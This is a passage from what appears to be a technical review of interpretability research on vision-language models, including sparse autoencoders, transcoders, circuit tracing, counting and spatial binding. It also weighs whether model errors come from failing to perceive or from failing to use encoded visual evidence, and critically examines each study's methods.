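$$\text{lamp} = (1,\ 0), \qquad \text{car} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad \text{dog} = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

The first neuron alone cannot distinguish a car from a dog. But we can identify an object by taking the dot product of its vector with each of the three directions and setting negative results to zero. For a lamp, this gives 1, 0 and 0. A picture with a lamp and a car gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which correctly identifies both. If all three objects are present, their vectors cancel, and the result is the same as for a picture with none of them. The scheme therefore works only when few of the concepts occur together.

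A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. It rewrites a vector $v$ as a usually much longer list of features $\phi(v)$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector from the list:

$$\phi(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(v - b)\big), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\phi(v) + b.$$

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|v - \hat{v}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\phi(v)\|_1.$$

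The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Many newer versions drop the second term and keep only the $K$ most active features. The autoencoder is trained without concept labels, so a researcher has to look at the images that activate a feature and decide what the feature represents.

### Scoring whether a feature stands for one concept

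Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained autoencoders on the CLIP image encoder used in LLaVA-1.5, mostly with $K = 20$. They scored each feature by how similar the images that activate it are. Let $\tilde{a}_n$ be the feature's activation for image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ the similarity of two images according to a separate image encoder. The score is the weighted average

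$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}.$$

The formula above follows the paper's description in words. The paper's printed formula divides by the number of image pairs instead, which would give every rarely active feature a score near zero. That doesn't fit the reported scores of up to 1.00.

Two photographs of traffic lights might have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, while a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. A feature with an activation of 1 for both traffic lights and 0 for the dog would score 0.8. If its activation for the dog were 0.5 instead, its score would drop to 0.45.

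The best original neuron scored 0.01 in every layer tested. In the better of two autoencoder designs, the best feature scored 0.82 to 0.86 when there were as many features as original neurons, and 1.00 when there were 64 times as many. Part of this gap comes from sparsity. An ordinary neuron is somewhat active for almost every image, which pulls its score towards the average similarity of all pairs. A feature that responds to only two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1, even if it is useless for everything else.

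A user study gives the score some independent support. Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 most activating images for each of two neurons and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 questions, the majority answer agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement rose from 55.7% when the two neurons' scores were nearly equal to 93.5% when they differed most. However, people saw only the most activating images, and a neuron may respond to quite different things when it is weakly active.

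Sparsity also loses information. With 20 active features, the reconstruction explained only 66.8% of the variance in the vectors.

Pach and colleagues inserted an autoencoder into LLaVA-1.5 and set chosen features to fixed values at every patch. When they turned up a "pencil" feature on a blank white image and asked for a love poem, the model wrote a poem about pencils. When they turned down a "knife" feature, the model first described the knives in a photograph as wooden utensils and then left them out. The language model evidently responds to these features, but the experiment doesn't show how much they contribute to an ordinary answer, because it forces them to chosen values across the whole picture.

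### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes a vector but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has nearly the same design but learns to predict a feed-forward network's output from its input, so it can stand in for that network. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained one for each of the 34 feed-forward networks (also called MLPs) in the language model of Gemma-3-4B:

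$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each transcoder has 163,840 features, of which only the 48 largest stay active at any position. The part of the output that it fails to reproduce,

$$e(x) = \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x),$$

enters the graph as an error node. A reader can then see when a result depends on something that the features do not describe.

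An attribution graph covers one image and one prompt. Its nodes are the input vectors, the active features, the error nodes and the possible output words. To compute the edges, Yang and colleagues freeze the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the choice of active features at their values for that input. The rest of the computation is linear, so the influence of a source $s$ on a target $t$ is

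$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)\top}\, J_{s \to t}\, f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)}$ is the direction it writes, and $f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J_{s \to t}$ describes how the layers in between transform what the source wrote. The edges into a target add up to its input. If a "hand" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards a "five" feature, the edge between them is 2. If all other edges into "five" add up to 1, the "hand" feature supplies two thirds of the input.

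Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information a head carried from one position to another, but not why the head attended to the first position. For a question about one object among many, choosing the right patches may be the most interesting step.

### A hand with six fingers

Yang and colleagues gave Gemma a picture of a hand with six fingers and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is". The model answered 5 and scored "6" no higher than unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. In the graph, they found a path from the image to the output "5" through a visual feature for a hand together with the number five. Features for the number two were also active, perhaps because hands come in pairs. They had found features for groups of three objects in another example, but found none here for six fingers or six objects. The model therefore seems to have recognised a hand and produced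 the usual number without counting.

The paper's main text describes features for the digit 6 as "suppressed" by stronger ones for hands, but its appendix reports that no feature for six appeared. Suppression would mean that the model had registered the sixth finger, while a missing feature might mean that it had not. The graph isn't enough to tell which happened, because Yang and colleagues prune weak nodes, and the transcoder may have failed to learn a feature for six even if the original model represents it.

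Yang and colleagues also had to draw the circuit by hand, by looking at the images that activated each feature most, deciding what the feature meant, and merging similar features into one node. They used attention rollout to guess which part of an image mattered, but they admit that these maps were often hard to read. They did not check whether a second person would draw the same circuit from a graph that may contain close to 2,000 features. Collecting activations for 1,000 features also takes about 20 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

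The interventions are better evidence than the drawings, but all of them ran on the replacement model, in which transcoders take the place of the original networks. In one, suppressing features for Mars and activating features taken from a picture of Earth changed the output to words related to Earth. This confirms that the features control the replacement model's output. Small errors can build up over 34 layers, and the paper doesn't report how often the replacement and the original give the same answer. It also reports no intervention on the six-finger circuit.

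Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, trained new transcoders for the same Gemma model. These transcoders left 4.9% of the variance unexplained in an average layer. They used the transcoders' features to rank image patches and removed the top-ranked ones. For caption words, this lowered the word's probability more than removing patches chosen with sparse autoencoders, although the main text supports the comparison only with examples, not averages. For questions such as "What is 20 + 30?", paired with an irrelevant photograph, removing the top patches had almost no effect, as expected.

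They also tried to predict hallucinations from the shape of the graphs, for instance from how far apart the connected tokens were. A classifier reached an AUROC of 0.68 on 150 answers. The random classifier they used for comparison scored 0.55 instead of the expected 0.50, so chance can affect the scores considerably in a sample of this size.

### The same question in text and in an image

In February 2025, Lin and colleagues called extracting task-specific circuits from multimodal models an open problem. Since then, researchers have extracted circuits for tasks with one-word answers in models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and have traced single prompts in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma. Text-only research has reached larger models, and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that attribution graphs already exist for production-scale models. Captions are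 also harder to trace because each token needs its own graph, so Yang and colleagues needed two for "sea otter".

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared how models answer the same question about an image and about a text. In one of the five tasks, the model counted bananas in either an image or a list of words. They studied Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, and treated each attention head or neuron at each position as a component. They used gradients to estimate how much the answer would change if a component took its value from a prompt with a different answer. They then put the highest-scoring components into the circuit and replaced all the others with their values from the other prompt.

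Their test of a circuit is how much of the correct answer's lead over the other answer it preserves:

$$F = \frac{D_{\text{circuit}} - D_{\text{none}}}{D_{\text{full}} - D_{\text{none}}}.$$

Here $D$ is the correct answer's score minus the other answer's, measured with only the circuit intact, with everything replaced, or with the full model. If the correct answer leads by 4 in the full model, trails by 4 with everything replaced, and leads by 2.4 with only the circuit intact, then $F$ is 6.4/8, or 0.8. Nikankin and colleagues kept the smallest circuit that scored above 0.8. On average, these circuits contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images.

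They measured the overlap between the text and image circuits as the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit, corrected for chance. The overlap averaged 18%, but it was close to zero at the positions that hold the picture or the text, 12% at the question, and 38% at the final position. This measure can be low even when the circuits share many components. For example, two circuits of 100 components each, with 55 in common, have an overlap of 55/145, or 38%, before the correction for chance.

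Nikankin and colleagues then swapped parts of the circuits. The image circuit worked almost as well with the text circuit's question part or final part as with its own. Swapping the parts that process the picture or text was no better than inserting random components. The models therefore take in pictures and text differently but handle the question in similar ways. The low overlap at the question is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms, because if many components can do the same job, several different circuits may pass the 0.8 test, and the method finds only one of them.

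They also found that visual tokens come to resemble the matching text mostly in later layers, after later positions have already taken information from them. This may be partly because the tokens were compared at the same layer, since Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens enter the model in a form that text reaches only in middle layers. Still, copying late visual states back into earlier layers raised accuracy on images by 4.6 points on average and closed about 32% of the gap to text, which supports the idea that the visual information arrives too late.

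### Counting dots

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) traced how Qwen2.5-VL-7B counts, using pairs of images that differed only in the number of black dots. With up to ten dots, the model counted correctly only 76% of the time. They patched states from the run on one image into the run on the other, for example from a five-dot image into a three-dot image. Up to about layer 15, patching the visual tokens changed the answer. Over layers 15 to 22, the effect moved to the marker that opens the model's reply, and it peaked there at layer 23. Patching the words of the question had almost no effect. This fits the earlier finding by Kim and colleagues that image information reaches these markers.

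Che and colleagues patched one attention head at a time and found that 43 of 784 heads had a clear effect on the count. They interpreted the heads with HeadLens, which translates a single head's output into words. Some heads in layers 18 to 24 attend to the dots and produce number words. Others, in later layers, attend little to the image and seem to collect numbers that earlier layers have computed. Heads near the input mostly produce words for colours and shapes. Che and colleagues also describe one head as aware of difficulty, because its output includes "unnecessary" for a single dot and Chinese words for "difficult" for many dots. This is a bold interpretation of a few decoded words, and they did not test it by changing the head's output.

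Che and colleagues consider a complete circuit from input to output intractable, because the models are large and have spare heads. They instead identify important heads and their likely roles. They don't show that these heads could do the counting on their own, something Nikankin and colleagues did show for their circuits.

They also compared the 20 most important heads for different tasks. The heads for counting and for tasks that need more reasoning overlapped by more than 33%, using the same measure as for the text and image circuits but without correcting for chance. Two sets of 20 with that overlap share at least half their heads, not a third as they describe it. Questions about colour shared few heads with the other tasks, so the overlap is not just heads that every answer needs.

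### Binding objects to positions

To name the colour of the square to the left of another, a model must connect each colour with a position. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied this in five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, using pictures of three items in a row or column.

In the first experiment, researchers copied the final token's hidden state from a source run into a target run. Suppose the target picture shows red, green and blue squares and the answer is "red", while the answer in the source run is "black", the colour of the rightmost square in its picture. If the copied state contains a colour, the target run should now answer "black". If it contains a position, the target run should answer "blue", the colour of its own rightmost square. In Qwen2-VL-7B, states from layers 20 to 22 produced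 "blue", and states from later layers produced "black". The model seems to select a position first and then look up the colour.

To find where the position information comes from, Cui and colleagues trained probes on the visual tokens of the objects and applied them to the background. The background tokens around an object also contained its position, in strips across the picture. They then exchanged the left and right strips with strips from a second image, chosen so that the colours stayed in place and only the encoder's information about position changed. The model then picked the square on the wrong side. It therefore relied on position information inside the vectors, even though the order of the tokens still indicated the correct side.

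Exchanging only the squares' own tokens did not reliably change the answer, and Cui and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over the background. However, this test replaces far fewer tokens than exchanging strips does. Each square covers 4 of the model's 144 visual tokens, while a strip is four of the grid's twelve columns wide. If the strips run the full height of the picture, exchanging two of them replaces two thirds of all visual tokens. Replacing only the background would test the conclusion more directly.

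When Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's position information, accuracy fell considerably but stayed above the 33.3% expected by chance. In this condition, exchanging only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 did change the answer, so the language model can work out the squares' order itself when the encoder doesn't supply it.

The mechanism also appears to matter in ordinary photographs. Cui and colleagues added the probes' position directions to every visual token while the models answered questions about where objects were. This corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4B's errors and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. They chose how strongly to add the directions separately for each photograph, which favours both the probe and random directions, but the gains persisted when they set the strength beforehand using other photographs.

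## Whether errors come from not seeing or from not using what was seen

A model that calls a red traffic light green may not have encoded the red, or it may have encoded the red but not used it in its answer. A better image encoder could help in the first case but would do little in the second. Several studies from 2026 attribute most errors to poor use of encoded information, while others that categorize the mistakes of newer models attribute most of them to perception. The findings differ partly because the studies use different criteria for whether a model has encoded something.

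### Blue bananas

A picture that contradicts general knowledge makes a convenient test. If a model answers "yellow" for a blue banana, it did not get the colour from the picture. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour. They applied the logit lens at the final position and compared the scores of "blue" and "yellow" at each layer. On average, "blue" first overtook "yellow" between 36% and 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model.

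To measure encoding, they also ran each model on the ordinary yellow banana and measured the distance between its hidden states for the two images at a layer before the crossover. If poor vision caused the errors, this distance should be smaller when the model favours "yellow". The average distance in right cases was between 0.81 and 1.20 times that in wrong cases. Six of the ten models showed no significant difference, and in three of the other four the distance was larger in wrong cases. In seven of the models, linear probes a tenth of the way into the network were also about equally confident in right and wrong cases.

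The distance shows that the two pictures produced different hidden states, but not that these states encoded "blue". There would also be a distance if they encoded only that something about the banana was odd. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific colour labels would be a more targeted test.

The encoding comparison may also have misclassified cases. It counts a case as wrong if "yellow" scores higher than "blue" after the last layer, which makes the smaller InternVL2 wrong on 43% of the pictures. But in a later experiment on 293 of the same pictures, that model was right 83.6% of the time before any intervention. It therefore probably answered many of the "wrong" cases correctly, and including them in the wrong group would make the right and wrong groups look more alike than they are.

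Across seven models, the success rate correlated strongly with the size of the visual answer's final lead (0.847) but only weakly with the distance between hidden states (0.198). Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that errors arise late, when the model weighs the picture against its prior. But they define success as a positive final lead, so a strong correlation between the two is almost guaranteed.

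### What swapping the visual tokens shows

They also tried activation patching on nine of the models, with 100 pictures each. They copied hidden states from the yellow-banana run into the blue-banana run at a layer near the crossover. Copying the states at every position changed 60% to 84% of the answers from the picture's colour to the usual one. Copying only the last position changed 0% to 1%. In most of the models, copying only the visual tokens' states had nearly the whole effect, and copying only the text tokens' states had almost none.

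These flips are weak evidence about how the model chooses between the picture and its general knowledge. The copied states come from a picture of a yellow banana, so from that layer on the model is in effect processing a picture of a yellow banana, and both the new picture and the language prior favour "yellow". A model with perfect vision and no language prior would change its answer too. The experiment does show that the answer depends on the image and that later layers still read the colour from the visual tokens.

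Patching in a green banana would distinguish between the two explanations. If the answer became "green", the model would be following the new picture, and if it became "yellow", the disturbance would have made the model fall back on its prior that bananas are yellow.

The near-zero effect at the last position probably occurs because later layers draw on the image again and undo the change, as with the weak early-layer effects in Palit and colleagues' study of BLIP. In the Qwen2-VL-7B examples, the patch was at layer 18. Cui and colleagues changed the same model's answers by copying the last position's state from layer 20 onwards. Patching the last position therefore works in these models, but only after the model has moved the answer there.

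Finally, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues steered three models by adding the average difference between recoloured and ordinary pictures to the hidden states, or by adjusting features from a sparse autoencoder. At the best of the five layers they tried, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.8 points. The largest gain was in InternVL2, where steering corrected 14 of about 48 errors but made 3 right answers wrong. These gains are modest if the model already represents the colour and fails only to use it. But the method makes the same change for every picture, so it can't specify blue for one and purple for another. A better-targeted intervention might correct more errors.

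### Estimating the share of errors with encoded evidence

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how many errors come from not seeing and how many from not using what was seen. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in ordinary photographs, with the possible answers listed in the question. For each wrong answer, they used a probe called VELens to check whether the model's hidden states supported the right one.

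VELens looks at the visual tokens inside a box that people have drawn around the object. At each layer, it ranks the vocabulary with the logit lens and computes

$$s = \frac{\text{competing words ranked below the correct word}}{\text{all competing words}}.$$

If "red" ranks above nine of ten other colours at a patch, that patch scores 0.9. VELens averages the patch scores in each layer and passes these averages to a small classifier trained on objects with known attributes. A second probe checks whether the model has located the object, and the evidence counts as encoded only if both probes detect it. The best combination reached an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

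By this measure, LLaVA had encoded the evidence in 84.4% of its errors and Qwen in 70.0%. Because a probe can miss evidence or report evidence that isn't there, Veikherman and colleagues also derived bounds. Let $d$ be the share of errors in which the probe detects the evidence. Let $d_+$ be the share after an edit that makes the object stand out, and $d_-$ the share after an edit that obscures it. The true share $\mu$ then satisfies

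$$1 - \frac{1-d}{1-d_-} \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; \frac{d}{d_+}.$$

If the probe detects evidence in 0.80 of the errors on the original pictures, 0.90 with the object highlighted and 0.30 with the object blurred, the lower bound is 1 − 0.20/0.70 = 0.71 and the upper bound is 0.80/0.90 = 0.89. In the study, the highlighting edit blurred everything around the object, and the obscuring edit added noise to the object. The lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

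The bounds assume that the probe detects evidence, when it is present, at least as often as in the highlighted pictures, and that it detects nothing, when evidence is absent, at least as often as in the obscured pictures. The lower bound follows from counting the errors in which the probe detects nothing. Errors without evidence make up a fraction $1-\mu$ of all errors, and the probe detects nothing in at least a fraction $1-d_-$ of them, so $(1-\mu)(1-d_-)$ cannot exceed $1-d$.

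Nobody can check this assumption directly, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. In the invented case, it requires the probe to raise a false alarm in at most 30% of the errors without evidence. If the false alarm rate were 60% and the probe detected real evidence 95% of the time, the true share of errors with evidence would be 57%, below the supposed minimum of 71%. The published figures imply false alarm limits of about 31% for LLaVA and 23% for Qwen.

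Higher rates are possible. Noise weakens every cue in the box at once, whereas a model that failed to encode a table's material may still have encoded that the object is a table, and that information alone could push "wood" up the ranking.

### What VELens counts as an unused answer

LLaVA got 39.2% of these simple questions wrong, and the labels may explain some of that. To shorten the lists of answers, Veikherman and colleagues merged "beige" into "white" and "octagonal" into "triangular", so a model that calls an octagonal sign "round" is marked wrong. VELens also doesn't require the patches to favour the right word more strongly than the word the model chose. If a beige sofa's patches favour both "white" and "brown" and the model answers "brown", the error can count as a case of unused evidence, even though "brown" may be a reasonable description.

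VELens also relies on a person to locate the object with a box before it reads the object's patches, while the model has to find the object itself. "Encoded" here means that the information can be read from the patches when the object's location is already known.

VELens also uses every layer, including the last. No other position uses the last layer's states at the visual tokens. In Qwen, evidence about colour rises sharply near the end of the network, and some of it may become readable too late to affect the answer, as Nikankin and colleagues suspected of visual information in general. But the logit lens works poorly at early layers, so the colour information may have been there earlier in a form that VELens can't detect.

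A correction test gives the diagnosis some causal support. Veikherman and colleagues made every text token attend more to the object's patches by multiplying those attention weights by about 7.4 before rescaling. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which VELens had detected evidence and 12% of the other errors, but it also made 4.7% of previously correct answers wrong.

The difference between 25.2% and 12% is what we would expect if the probe detects something useful. But about three quarters of the supposedly usable evidence remained unused. The 12% must come from evidence the probe missed or from disturbances that happened to produce the right option. Such disturbances presumably account for part of the 25.2% too.

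Earlier work reached similar conclusions without estimating a share of errors. According to Veikherman and colleagues, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) showed that information easily recovered from the image encoder's intermediate layers may have no influence on the answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* supports the same conclusion, since it found wrong answers despite well-placed attention, but well-placed attention is weaker evidence than a successful probe that the information was encoded.

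### Ostriches with three legs

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on pairs of pictures that differ in a count, such as an ordinary ostrich and one with a third leg added. The model counted correctly in 138 of 197 ordinary pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it counted the ordinary picture correctly, it gave the same count for the edited picture.

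They trained probes to read the count from the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. In 49.8% of the cases where this model followed its prior, a probe gave the true count a probability above 50% at some intermediate layer. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the share was 62.5%. In these cases the count had therefore reached the position where the model writes its answer, which is stronger evidence than finding it at the visual tokens. But the probes were nonlinear and may have computed part of the count themselves. In the remaining cases, about half for the smaller model, no probe reached that threshold.

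Zhou and colleagues then copied the state at the last position from the run on the edited picture into the run on the ordinary picture, one layer at a time, and measured how much the score of the edited count rose relative to that of the usual count. The average rise was 0.067 for the output of layer 26, 0.223 for layer 27 and 0.301 after the final layer. Within layer 27, nearly all of the increase came from attention.

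Replacing the state after the final layer reproduces the scores for the edited picture, so 0.301 is the entire average effect of adding the leg. This effect multiplies the odds of "3" against "2" by about 1.35, far too little to overturn a strong preference for "2".

Zhou and colleagues conclude that visual evidence has little influence until the late layers. The weak effect of earlier patches doesn't establish that, because later layers could read the two legs again, as with the last-position patches in the banana study.

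### Answers that survive blurring

In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues blurred the pictures of twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until object outlines were unrecognisable. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it matched the original at every step:

$$C_k = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[\text{answer at step } j = \text{original answer}].$$

An answer counts as stable only if it stays the same through all seven steps, so one that changes at the third step and returns at the sixth is excluded. On average, 32.2% of answers were stable for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 28.7% for the 7B version and 48.1% for LLaVA-1.6-7B. Accuracy among the stable answers was slightly higher than the original accuracy on all questions.

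This requirement is meant to exclude lucky matches. On a yes/no question, seven independent guesses would all match the original answer less than 1% of the time. However, a model that can't make out the picture probably gives the same default answer at each step instead of guessing independently.

A model that sees clear pictures well might say "no" whenever it can't make out the object. If half of its original answers were "no", those answers would survive every step, with accuracy about as high as before, while its overall accuracy would fall towards 50%. The results on RePOPE, the relabelled version of POPE, look much like this. About half of the answers survived, with an accuracy of 93.3%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. The test shows that many answers the benchmark counts as correct need no visual detail, but a model may still have used that detail when it was available.

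### Reinforcement learning and the image encoder

In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of an improvement rather than an error. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, in four environments, including a map with holes to avoid and a box-pushing puzzle. The training also improved the model's answers to simple visual questions, such as how many holes are on a map, by up to about 11 points.

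The accuracy of probes on the image encoder's output hardly changed during training. For the map, it stayed between 65.6% and 68.9%, while the accuracy of a probe halfway through the language model rose from 80.6% to a peak of 93.3%. These results fit better with a model that learned to use what its encoder already supplied than with the idea, which the title might suggest, that poor perception remains the obstacle.

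The encoder probes also show that a low probe score doesn't mean the information is missing. The language model receives the picture only through the encoder, so it can't contain more information about the picture than the encoder's output. Yet for the box-pushing puzzle, the probe inside the untrained language model was right 47.9% of the time, while the encoder probe never exceeded 23.6%. The encoder's output must therefore have contained information that its probe couldn't extract.

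Before training, the model answered only 28.9% of the map questions correctly, compared with 80.6% for the probe halfway through the language model. The model therefore seems to have left much of the evidence unused. However, the probe had been trained on maps from the same game and the model had not, so part of the gap may be due to that training.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues tested the role of attention by increasing the untrained model's attention to the visual tokens in the second half of its layers. Accuracy rose on all four tasks, by 5.0 points for the map, 2.9 for the puzzle, 1.8 for navigation and 1.1 for reading playing cards. The percentages fit test sets of about 180 maps, 140 puzzles and 180 pairs of cards. If so, the model got only nine more maps, four more puzzles and two more pairs of cards right.

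### Errors put down to perception

Some questions about a picture require both recognizing what it shows and knowing a fact about it. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) asked four models such questions, for example where a pictured insect is native to. A model passed the recognition check if it answered "yes" when asked whether the picture showed the correct species and "no" for three wrong ones. If it passed but answered the original question wrongly, they asked that question again with the species named.

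The table gives the range across the four models, as a share of all questions.

| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Recognised it, but failed even when given the name | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Recognised it, and succeeded when given the name | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |

Failure to recognise the subject was common, but a missing fact was usually the larger problem. In the last row, the model had the fact and recognised the subject but didn't connect the two, so these cases are the closest to unused evidence. The check probably understates recognition failures, because confirming a name is easier than producing it and the wrong names were picked at random from the same broad group. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be able to tell a pale tussock moth from three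 other insects without being able to identify it unaided.

Results from the newest models give the most support to the view that errors start with perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent commercial models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%.

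A language model assigned these causes by reading one failed answer for each combination of model and question, along with the picture and the correct answer. A second model chose the same cause 84% of the time. Neither could examine the hidden states of the model being tested. If a model counts four mugs where there are five, its written answer is the same whether it never encoded the fifth mug or encoded it and left it out. "Perception error" in this study therefore means that the model got the content of the picture wrong, which would also describe answering "yellow" for a blue banana.

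*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models to perception and 41% to inferring something that the picture doesn't show directly. The most common single cause, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue. A model can miss a cue that its encoder has recorded, so these figures don't separate failures to see from failures to use what was seen.

Kelly and colleagues also found that in only 8% of wrong answers, a model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the changed detail. That figure includes questions without pictures, so conflicts with general knowledge, such as the blue banana, seem to explain few of these models' everyday mistakes.

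They also varied how long the models reasoned. For Gemini 4 Carbon, reducing the reasoning effort lowered the share of question groups it answered with complete consistency by 42.4 points in mathematics and rule-following, but by only 3.1 points in vision. If the visual tokens contained evidence the model had not used, longer reasoning would give it more chances to use that evidence. The small difference in vision therefore weakly suggests that the evidence is missing from the tokens, although a model may also misread the same tokens in the same way each time.

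### Whether the studies disagree

The studies apply very different standards for what a model has seen.

| Study | Sign that the model saw the evidence | Cases without that sign |
|---|---|---|
| Veikherman and colleagues | Right word ranks high at the object's patches | 16% and 30% of errors |
| Zhou and colleagues | Probe reads the right count at the last position | 50% and 38% of errors that follow the prior |
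| Vo and colleagues | Model confirms the right name and rejects three others | 6–26% of all questions |
| Kelly and colleagues | A judge finds no perception error in the answer | 73% of wrong answers |

Two methods can classify the same error differently, so the percentages don't contradict one another. If a model's patches favour "red" but it answers "green", VELens would count the red as encoded, while a judge reading the answer would call it a perception error.

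The studies also test different tasks. The colour of a large object is easy to find in the hidden states, and studies of colour mostly attribute errors to poor use of that information. The errors Kelly and colleagues report come mainly from counting and from judging positions and directions, which depend on small details and on relations between objects. Even in VELens, the probes did worse on shape than on colour or material. A model could plausibly encode most colours but lose many counts, and no study has applied the same internal test to both colour and counting errors on a large scale.

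Successful decoding alone doesn't show that a model has "encoded" a count in the sense of having seen it, because a powerful enough probe could recover the count from the raw pixels. A more useful standard is whether the rest of the model can produce the right answer from the visual tokens it already has. For wrong counts, researchers could hold those tokens fixed, change only what later positions read from them, and measure what share of the answers become correct. They could then restore the original attention, replace the tokens with ones from a clearer picture of the same scene, and compare the two rates. Both steps require access to the model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for the commercial systems in *Humanity's First Exam*.

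## Using the findings to repair and speed up models

If a model holds the right evidence but answers wrongly, changing how it uses that evidence should correct the answer. Researchers have based repairs on this idea and on related findings about attention and the language prior. A successful repair does not by itself confirm the finding behind it, because accuracy can also rise for unrelated reasons.

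### Subtracting the language prior

Contrastive decoding rests on the finding that a model leans more on its language prior when it cannot see well. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, added noise to a photograph of a black banana. As the noise increased, the probability of "black" fell and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green". Their method runs the model on both the clear photograph $v$ and a noisy copy $v'$, and combines the scores of each candidate word $w$ before softmax:

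$$\ell_{\text{new}}(w) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell(w \mid v) - \alpha\,\ell(w \mid v').$$

The strength $\alpha$ is usually 1. Suppose "yellow" scores 3.0 with the clear photograph and 2.8 with the noisy one, while "black" scores 2.6 and 0.5. The new scores are 2 × 3.0 − 2.8 = 3.2 for "yellow" and 2 × 2.6 − 0.5 = 4.7 for "black". Counting only these two words, the probability of "black" rises from 40% to 82%.

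This works because the noise lowered "black" by 2.1 and "yellow" by only 0.2. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule: the right word's lead over a wrong one changes by $\alpha(\Delta_{\text{right}} - \Delta_{\text{wrong}})$, where $\Delta$ is how far the distortion lowers each word's score. If the noise had lowered "yellow" to 1.5 and "black" to 2.4, the new scores would be 4.5 for "yellow" and 2.8 for "black", and the probability of "black" would fall to 15%.

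Leng and colleagues also discard every word whose probability given the clear photograph is less than a tenth of the top word's. This plausibility constraint is meant to stop the subtraction from favoring nonsensical words.

The method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's random COCO questions from 83.3% to 87.7%. Recall rose from 72.8% to 83.3% while precision fell slightly, so the model answered "yes" more often. The baseline was direct sampling, which draws each answer at random according to its probability, although greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely answer, is the more natural choice for a yes/no question.

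### Other explanations for the gain

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) attribute the improvement to the extra "yes" answers and to the plausibility constraint. To test the first explanation, they built two sham methods that do not target hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other forces a "yes" whenever the two answers are almost equally likely. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's results on COCO questions with greedy decoding.

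| Method | Accuracy, random | Share of "yes" | Accuracy, adversarial | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding alone | 87.1% | 39.2% | 83.6% | 42.6% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6% | 46.4% | 81.9% | 53.1% |
| Prompt that favours "yes" | 87.6% | 40.2% | 83.7% | 44.0% |
| Forced "yes" in close cases | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.6% | 50.1% |

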